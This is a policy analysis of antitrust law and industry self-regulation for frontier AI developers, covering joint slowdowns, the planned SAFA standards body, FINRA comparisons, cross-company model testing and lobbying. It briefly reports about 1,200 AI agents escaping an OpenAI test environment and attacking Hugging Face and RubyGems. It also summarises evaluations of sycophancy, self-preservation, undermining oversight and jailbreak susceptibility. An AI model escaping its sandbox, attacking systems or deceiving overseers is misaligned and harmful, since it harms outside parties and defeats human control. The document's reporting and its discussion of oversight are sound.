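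Rivals can test one another's released models at fairly low legal risk because any customer can already use them. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's commercial models. Each would promise not to keep the other's data. These terms limit the legal risk, but tests of models already on the market would come too late to stop a dangerous release.

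Common standards can help competition by letting customers compare products. But they are riskier than sharing threat data, because firms can write a standard to suit themselves. For example, a rule requiring every developer to be able to switch off its model remotely would exclude all open-weight models. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter AI Central, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can go on sale. SAFA will face this suspicion if three leading developers write its standards.

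Under European Commission guidelines, a standard normally raises no objection if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. An open committee like the one drafting INCITS 594 meets these conditions much more easily than a group limited to six members.

When one member of an industry body owns part of another, outsiders have more reason to doubt that the two make their decisions independently. Microsoft, for example, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

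### Why an agreed slowdown is the hardest case

Felstead analyses the most detailed proposal for a joint pause, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

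The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. But a developer that pauses alone mostly lets someone else take the lead. If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it outright. Felstead finds an intermediate version easier to defend, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. One firm's failed test would still keep another firm's product off the market.

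A pause works only if each developer can trust the others to stop, so it needs firm commitments, notification, checks and consequences for cheating. These same features would prove to a court that the rivals had made an agreement.

Some lawyers think developers could avoid the problem by describing their cooperation differently. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, and that they could have proposed joint safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under this doctrine, courts judge a restriction by its effects if a legitimate joint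 project reasonably needs it.

Lawrence's argument is plausible when developers share a safety project that would fail without a short delay, but weaker when the delay is itself the project. A body could reduce the legal risk by having members agree on a test and leaving each to decide what to do about a bad result. But then no member would know whether the others would stop.

### Existing protections and their limits

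Firms that want reassurance before they start a project can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, though courts may find the letter's reasoning persuasive. The firms also have to describe their plan precisely, which is easier for a jailbreak database than for a slowdown of unknown length.

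The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and firms that notify the government of their venture can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss. In the earlier example, this would reduce damages from $360 million to $120 million. But Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so a joint slowdown could not qualify, though a joint safety laboratory could.

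Congress extended the act to standards organisations in 2004. To qualify, an organisation needs open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal. The Forum would probably fail this test if it wrote standards itself. The extension protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in its work, so a member could still face triple damages.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a smaller range of activities. Under the act, firms do not violate antitrust law by exchanging technical signs of cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. Information about a jailbreak that makes a model help hackers might well qualify, but a jailbreak that makes it help with a biological weapon fits the wording poorly. The protection has also been unreliable, since the act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress took several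 weeks to revive it with a short extension. Lawyers for an industry body should therefore check that the act is in force before each new project that depends on it.

American law also protects firms that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would hurt their competitors. Members of an industry body can therefore ask Congress for a mandatory slowdown with much less legal risk than if they arranged one themselves.

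The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between rivals in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for cooperation that was unlikely to harm competition. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public for advice on a replacement. Comments closed in May, and AI Central reported in July that no replacement had appeared.

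Good working rules reduce the risk whatever the state of the guidance. A lawyer should approve the agenda and attend any meeting where rivals discuss sensitive subjects. Members should not discuss prices, customers, training budgets or release dates. Mondaq also advises members to define each project narrowly, make business decisions independently and consider whether the project shuts anyone out.

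Suppose an engineer wants to warn other members that a new model gives dangerous help with viruses. She can describe the test and a safeguard that worked, but she should leave out the model's planned March release, because other members don't need the date to test their own models. If a colleague from another company offers to hold back his model if she holds back hers, the lawyer should end the discussion and record the objection. Each company can still delay its own release after hearing the warning, as long as it decides alone.

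### The dispute over Amodei's waiver

The question became urgent after July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test at OpenAI. Holland & Knight reports that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. On September 12, Amodei cited the incident in "We Must Pace the Frontier", his essay calling for AI development to slow down but not stop altogether.

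He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before further development or release. Developers might also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, coordination would extend to authoritarian governments.

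Amodei acknowledged that the second step raised legal problems. He wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But his proposed limits on development go well beyond conversations, and a waiver that covered only conversations would not protect an agreement that resulted from them.

Other leaders responded the same day. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development but said the companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

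On September 15 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He called the combination "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading firms from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. That same day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver.

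The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on September 17 that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he had offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked for one. The companies later sought much more than a narrow waiver for conversations. By October 7, they had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

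### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. The Los Angeles Times published the Associated Press story on the case as *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), and The Korea Times published a fuller version.

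The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several developers. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since the employees were asking for government action.

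The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. US courts require more than evidence that rivals said or did similar things. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, which OpenAI could do alone, and Musk's three words made no specific commitment. The reported statements don't include a date, a limit on training or a list of models to delay. But an agreement can be unlawful without being written or secret, and a public proposal followed by public acceptances within hours is at least awkward for the companies.

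The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. If OpenAI delayed a model because its own tests went badly, they could hardly blame the delay on an agreement with Anthropic. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company has to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages before it wins.

### Does the law prevent useful safety work?

Supporters of clearer protection argue that companies avoid even lawful cooperation when they are unsure what the law allows. Felstead makes this case while opposing a general exemption for AI developers. A company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation as well as the chance of losing, and cooperation on safety brings in little revenue to offset that risk. Anthropic has said that clarity on antitrust would help determine how developers can work together on safety standards. Uncertainty has reportedly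 limited what companies share about distillation, for example.

Much of this evidence comes from companies that would benefit from looser rules, and outsiders cannot easily count the projects that lawyers stopped. The Forum's history suggests that legal uncertainty does not prevent all cooperation. Its members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the government withdrew its guidelines, though they may have shared less than they would have with better guidance.

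Opponents of an exemption fear that it would protect the companies that are already ahead. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs by having Anthropic accept outside evaluators voluntarily, then asking governments to impose them on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, far more than a start-up could pay. Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

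These critics are right that there is a commercial motive, but a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. The cost to start-ups depends on how the rule is written. A requirement that applied only to frontier developers would spare most small firms, though it could still burden a challenger as it caught up with the leaders.

Former officials have argued instead that an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise holds that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

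Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a similar view in November. Asked how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, they opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought that an exemption written by Congress could soon be out of date, while agencies can easily amend guidance. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber published selected answers without a count, so its summary is a better guide to the arguments than to how many experts hold each view.

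Guidance is probably enough for threat sharing, joint tests and open standards, where the law is already fairly permissive and companies mostly need reassurance. It would do much less for an agreed slowdown. Agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot create an exemption that binds private plaintiffs, and an American exemption would have no force in Europe. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have to persuade legislators as well as regulators.

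Congress could allow a coordinated slowdown in two ways. Felstead suggests amending the research act to permit temporary limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk and are set through a transparent, reviewable process. Alternatively, Congress could require every frontier developer to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying this requirement, and it would also bind developers that refuse to cooperate. Amodei wrote in his original essay that regulation covering all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's follow-up proposes principles for such legislation. If Congress set the thresholds, an industry body could still supply the tests and technical advice without its members making agreements with one another about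 their products.

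## Checking compliance and imposing penalties

Members of an industry body may agree on a norm and then break it when an important product launch is at stake. The Frontier Model Forum could do little about this, since none of its three mandates lets it audit or punish members. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on the industry body for American brokerage firms, which can do both.

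### What enforcement requires

Enforcement starts with a rule that an outsider can check, such as a maximum score on a named test by a set deadline. Developers' own policies don't always contain such rules. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

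The body also needs access to evidence. A developer's reported score proves little if the developer ran the test ten times and submitted the best result, or tested a different version from the one it released. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give much deeper access to four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), and can question the engineers. Apollo will use its access to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

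These agreements provide access but only limited independence. OpenAI chose the evaluators, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. An industry body could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. It would also need people from outside the member companies to decide whether a member had broken a rule.

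A penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed what the member gains by cheating. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping a required test, and the body catches 20% of such violations. The fine must exceed $250 million to make cheating unprofitable on average, because 20% of $250 million is $50 million.

A voluntary body can't collect a fine larger than membership is worth to a member, because members can resign. If membership is worth $100 million in this example, the body would have to catch more than half of violations, rather than 20%, for fines to deter cheating. The body could also publish its findings, since a company can't escape bad publicity by resigning.

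### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit, but brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to join it. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, resolves disputes and monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Member fees pay for this. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms with a staff of roughly 4,000, and its fines typically total tens of millions of dollars a year.

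FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. Eastland and Cook write in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the SEC essentially delegates the oversight of brokers to FINRA. The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes, so large brokers can't simply persuade FINRA to drop a rule they dislike.

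FINRA examines its members regularly and can demand documents and testimony from them. If its staff conclude that a firm has broken a rule, the firm can settle or defend itself before a hearing panel. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Penalties range from fines to suspension and expulsion. A firm that resigns or is expelled generally can't go on trading for the public, so a broker that wants to stay in business can't avoid discipline by resigning.

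FINRA's case against Robinhood, an online broker popular with inexperienced investors, shows how this works. In March 2020 Robinhood's systems failed during heavy trading, and customers could not get into their accounts. FINRA's investigators found that the firm had also given millions of customers false or misleading information, including wrong account balances. Robinhood had relied on software to approve customers for options trading, a risky kind of investment, including thousands for whom it was unsuitable.

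Robinhood settled in June 2021 without admitting or denying the findings, waiving its right to a hearing. It agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation to customers, plus interest. Together these made up the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered. The fine alone was about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue of $959 million. The case ended almost 16 months after the March 2020 failures. That may be acceptable for a broker, but a frontier developer could release several models in that time, so an AI body would also need a way to act before a case was over.

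FINRA's critics doubt that it is strict enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly.

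SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, provides more specific evidence. FINRA gained the power to warn investors about high-risk brokerage firms by labeling them "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. Using public records of complaints and past violations, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of brokers, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Compulsory membership keeps firms from leaving, but it doesn't make their regulator willing to punish them.

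### Hassabis's proposal

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA and under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the budget would have to be large enough to attract excellent specialists and pay for the computing power that testing requires.

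The board of Hassabis's proposed watchdog would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that independent members should form a majority. This would avoid the main weakness of the Forum's board, whose members all work for the companies they would have to judge.

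The standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that met certain thresholds on them would count as frontier. Other models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The definition would apply to open and closed models from any country.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body might replace outdated tests every quarter.

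Developers would help design the tests at first. Later, the body would write its own and keep the questions secret so that companies couldn't train their models to do well on them. This would make the results much more trustworthy, but only if the body could hire people as capable as the developers' specialists.

Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before they could deploy a frontier model in the United States. Losing the American market would hurt much more than most fines. The threat would be weaker against a foreign developer of open-weight models, since Americans could still download the weights from abroad. Kahn adds that the scheme wouldn't stop a foreign government from developing a dangerous model for its own use.

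The voluntary phase has gaps. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer could submit a model the day before release and still comply. Kahn reports the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger requirement. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by when. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and the scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but called for a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

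Hassabis would even let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Federal oversight matters because a private body that coordinated one on its own would run into competition law.

Amodei had proposed a stronger alternative. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the day it opened. His plan depends on the government building a competent agency quickly, while Hassabis's depends on companies accepting tests before they are required to.

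### From a federal plan to SAFA

Hassabis's idea soon won support from people who rarely agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Eastland and Cook wrote that week that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. They found it unclear how the regulator would be funded, what it would test and what the SEC's role would be. The SEC has long supervised a self-regulatory organisation, but it has little experience of judging whether an AI model could help someone make a virus.

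The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. According to Stan, the order failed to win enough support within the administration.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn about The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The three companies turned to private self-regulation because their attempt to get federal oversight had stalled.

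OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported the plans for SAFA. SAFA is still a plan, as none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch by early December, though some websites describe it as already in operation.

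李 lists four planned tasks for SAFA. It would support third-party testing before a model's release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, and decide which organisations and individuals are qualified to audit developers.

Control over auditors may be SAFA's best source of influence. A developer could ignore a standard it disliked, but an auditor that approved careless work could lose its qualification and then its customers. This works only if customers or governments insist on qualified auditors. SAFA may also arrive late. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

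The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology officials, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

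Both possible advisers know the subject well, but their conflicts of interest show how hard it is to find independent experts in a small field. METR evaluates OpenAI's models, so Barnes would have to stay out of any decision about whether METR qualified as an auditor. Christiano would have to stay out of cases about OpenAI.

### SAFA's open questions

SAFA has not settled who may join. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under SAFA's standards later if they become capable enough. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to judge this, so three leading companies would decide which of their competitors' models need assessment. Some people in the industry therefore fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry.

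Leaving Meta and open-weight developers out at first would probably make the launch easier. But companies outside the body when it writes its standards have less reason to accept them later. SAFA could invite these developers to help draft the standards before their models are subject to assessment.

The division of work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, is also undecided. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to run increasingly complex tests and want to add more resources. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

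CAISI could sensibly run the tests that need classified information, and SAFA the routine tests that any qualified laboratory can repeat. If both ran the same tests, a developer might quote whichever result was more favourable. CAISI and SAFA could prevent this by agreeing in advance which result counts.

SAFA also overlaps with the White House accord, whose signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). SAFA's three founders are among the six companies that signed the accord, and it would be awkward if all six agreed on one set of standards while those three wrote another.

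The biggest gap is the lack of announced penalties. The following table compares SAFA with FINRA and with Hassabis's original idea.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | US law, through the SEC | The federal government | The companies' own agreement |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
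| Government supervision | The SEC | Yes; he names no agency | None |
| Rules | Conduct of brokerage firms and their staff | Tests for frontier models, plus recommended practices | Testing, incident reports, past promises and auditors |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | The body tests models, partly with federal agencies | Third-party tests and qualified auditors; SAFA's own testing is undecided |
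| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No US deployment for models that fail, once testing is compulsory | Not announced |
| Funding | Member fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |

SAFA resembles FINRA mainly because it would be an industry organisation that writes standards. FINRA can punish brokers because the law requires them to belong to it, but a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models.

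SAFA could still use contracts to gain some power to penalize its members, though not outsiders. Each member could agree to pay a deposit of, for example, $100 million and let an independent panel keep part of it after a violation. Because SAFA would already hold the money when a dispute began, a guilty member couldn't avoid the fine by resigning. Members would have to accept this before they knew who would break a rule, which is when they are most likely to agree to it.

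According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum was sceptical about the whole plan, saying that a new organisation may not solve the problem and that companies and policymakers sometimes create one to respond to public concern. SAFA could answer this criticism by publishing its penalties before it opens and naming the first member that breaks a rule.

### Developers testing one another

Rivals can also check each other's models without a central inspector. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results on August 27.

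*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. Anthropic tested models for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It also tested whether models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. All the tests used simulated situations, with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off.

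Switching off safeguards such as filters lets testers see how the model itself behaves and how much depends on the filters to block dangerous answers. The results don't show how often real users would receive such answers, because a filter might normally block them first.

According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but some results were worrying. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

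VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found that reasoning models, including o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. The two accounts rate o4-mini differently, perhaps because resisting a jailbreak differs from refusing a plainly harmful request. An agreed set of tests would have made the results easier to compare.

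The exercise shows that competitors can examine each other's products and publish unflattering results without a central authority. A rival's testers bring expertise that few outsiders have and may think of attacks the developer's own staff missed. OpenAI (2025) presented the work as a way to keep testing models against new and challenging scenarios.

However, the tests were weak enforcement. The companies hadn't agreed on what score counted as failure, and a bad result carried no penalty beyond embarrassment. The tests also came too late to affect a release. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was much less sycophantic.

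Mutual testing also has an incentive problem. A company may exaggerate a competitor's faults to win customers, or play them down because that competitor will soon test its models in return. Retaliation is easy when only two companies test each other, but a body with six members could assign testers at random and have a third company repeat any disputed test. The American nuclear industry uses a related approach in its peer inspections, where staff from some plants help inspect others.

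The two companies may repeat the exercise under a binding agreement they were reportedly negotiating in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, notes that nobody has presented the agreement as complete and that its terms may change. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, it is also unclear whether the companies had finalised it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and another software service, RubyGems.

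The reported terms would give each company access through an API, the connection that lets customers' software send requests to a model. This is much less than OpenAI has promised its four outside evaluators, who can see source code and training data. The agreement would exclude unreleased models, so testing might not reveal what happens inside a company's own test environment, where the Hugging Face incident began. The promise not to keep each other's data protects trade secrets but could make a disputed result harder to check later, unless an independent organisation kept a copy.

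### Grading their own work

Critics object that self-regulation lets companies judge their own conduct. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, accepts that developers have deep technical expertise and should inform federal rules, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. It adds that over the past year developers have retreated from safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves.

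David Robinson, who helped lead OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, made a similar criticism of the White House accord in October, calling it "no substitute for hard law" in Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself*. SAFA would be open to the same objection if it began without government supervision or penalties.

Supporters are partly right that only developers have enough expertise. Developers know how they built their models and have the computing power to test them at scale. But outsiders can also do a good deal if they have access. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to help write the tests, but a poor reason to let them decide who has passed.

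Even independent experts may struggle to keep up with AI systems. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An industry body could help by giving auditors new tests and early access to systems, though it would have to keep some tests secret from its own members.

The argument from speed is stronger. Robinson himself said that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious bills before Congress in December, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a new generation appeared every eight weeks, developers would release about nine in that time. The bill would almost immediately let the government issue emergency orders to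 halt a model, so there would be some protection during that period.

The industry has not been especially fast so far either. In July, Hassabis hoped to have a body operating before the end of the year, but SAFA's planners now allow for a launch in 2027. After the launch, the body would still have to write its standards, qualify auditors and decide what to do about violations.

A private body could be useful until legislation passes if it kept its member companies from controlling its verdicts. Members could supply money and technical advice, while an independent majority on the board approved the tests and a separate panel decided cases. The founding agreement could also set a date for an outside review of whether voluntary testing was working, and commit members to supporting compulsory tests if it wasn't.

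## Speaking to governments

Officials who write rules for frontier models get much of their knowledge about the models from developers. An industry body can supply that knowledge from one place, but its members have a financial stake in the rules. The Frontier Model Forum deals with this conflict of interest by refusing to lobby. Its members lobby separately, often for opposite policies. In autumn 2026, they made promises to governments in groups, none of which included all six members.

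### Informing, commenting and lobbying

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require developers to test new models for dangerous biological knowledge. If a senator's staff ask an industry body how long such a test takes, and it answers four weeks, it is informing officials. If the bill passes and an agency drafts a testing procedure, the body may recommend running the test with the model's safeguards switched off, which is commenting on a technical rule. But if the body urges senators to reject the bill, it is lobbying for a policy.

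The Frontier Model Forum informs and comments, but according to its *Our mission* page, it "does not engage in lobbying". This rule restricts only the Forum, so its members are free to lobby.

To keep officials informed, the Frontier Model Forum joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, as a founding member in February 2024. It also filed five public comments with US federal bodies, four between September 2024 and September 2025 and one in March 2026. Most dealt with technical subjects, such as AI models for chemistry and biology or the outline of a testing standard. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), for example, welcomed CAISI's work on voluntary guidelines for the security of AI agents.

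One comment, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), came closer to general policy. It answered a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan, which covers federal AI policy as a whole.

### Meserole's testimony to Congress

Much of Meserole's testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, was informational. He argued that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by early 2026. Three leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos scored 93%.

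He also asked officials to build on existing channels, which he said would be faster than setting up new institutions. These channels include the voluntary links between individual developers and CAISI, the Forum's own agreement, and the sharing centres that already serve other industries. Besides clearer antitrust guidance, he wanted officials to explain what export control law allows companies to share, and when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. Companies will hesitate to send an agency a jailbreak report if they expect it to become public.

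In keeping with the no-lobbying rule, he did not ask Congress to pass or defeat a bill, license developers or override state laws.

His advice still favoured some institutions over others. If officials rely on existing channels, the Forum keeps an important role, and officials have less reason to create an office with the power to demand information. The dispute over Claude Fable 5, which began a week after the hearing, suggests that the existing channels were not enough, though he may be right that new institutions take too long.

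### Where advice becomes lobbying

Mark Fagan defines lobbying broadly, as any attempt to influence policymaking. Under that definition, the Forum lobbies whenever it answers a request for comments. Fagan told Confino in an interview for *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that he assumes nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist. He added that regulators will always know less than the companies about how a model works.

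An industry body's technical advice can be accurate and still save its members a lot of money. Suppose an agency proposes that developers retest a model after each of its 20 updates a year. The industry body points out that most updates change very little and recommends testing only the four largest. This advice may be correct, but if each test costs $500,000, it also saves the body's six members $48 million a year.

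The argument for a narrower definition of lobbying is that public advice and private persuasion need different safeguards. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, the main US law on registering lobbyists, generally exempts testimony to congressional committees and answers to an agency's published request for comments. Other people can read and contradict these statements, which they can't do with a private conversation. And if all technical advice counted as lobbying, a body with a no-lobbying rule could not warn an agency that the agency's test was faulty.

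The narrower definition makes more sense for a technical body, as long as it publishes its advice. It could also disclose which members helped write a comment and whether the recommended change would save them money. Fagan thinks that policymakers, not companies, have to prevent undue influence. They can do so by putting the same technical questions to researchers who are not paid by any developer.

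### Why the members have no common policy

The no-lobbying rule also means the Forum doesn't have to resolve its members' disagreements over regulation, which it would struggle to do. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI wanted regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic called for stricter rules and supported state efforts such as those in New York and California. Anthropic (2026) wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and, ultimately, block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

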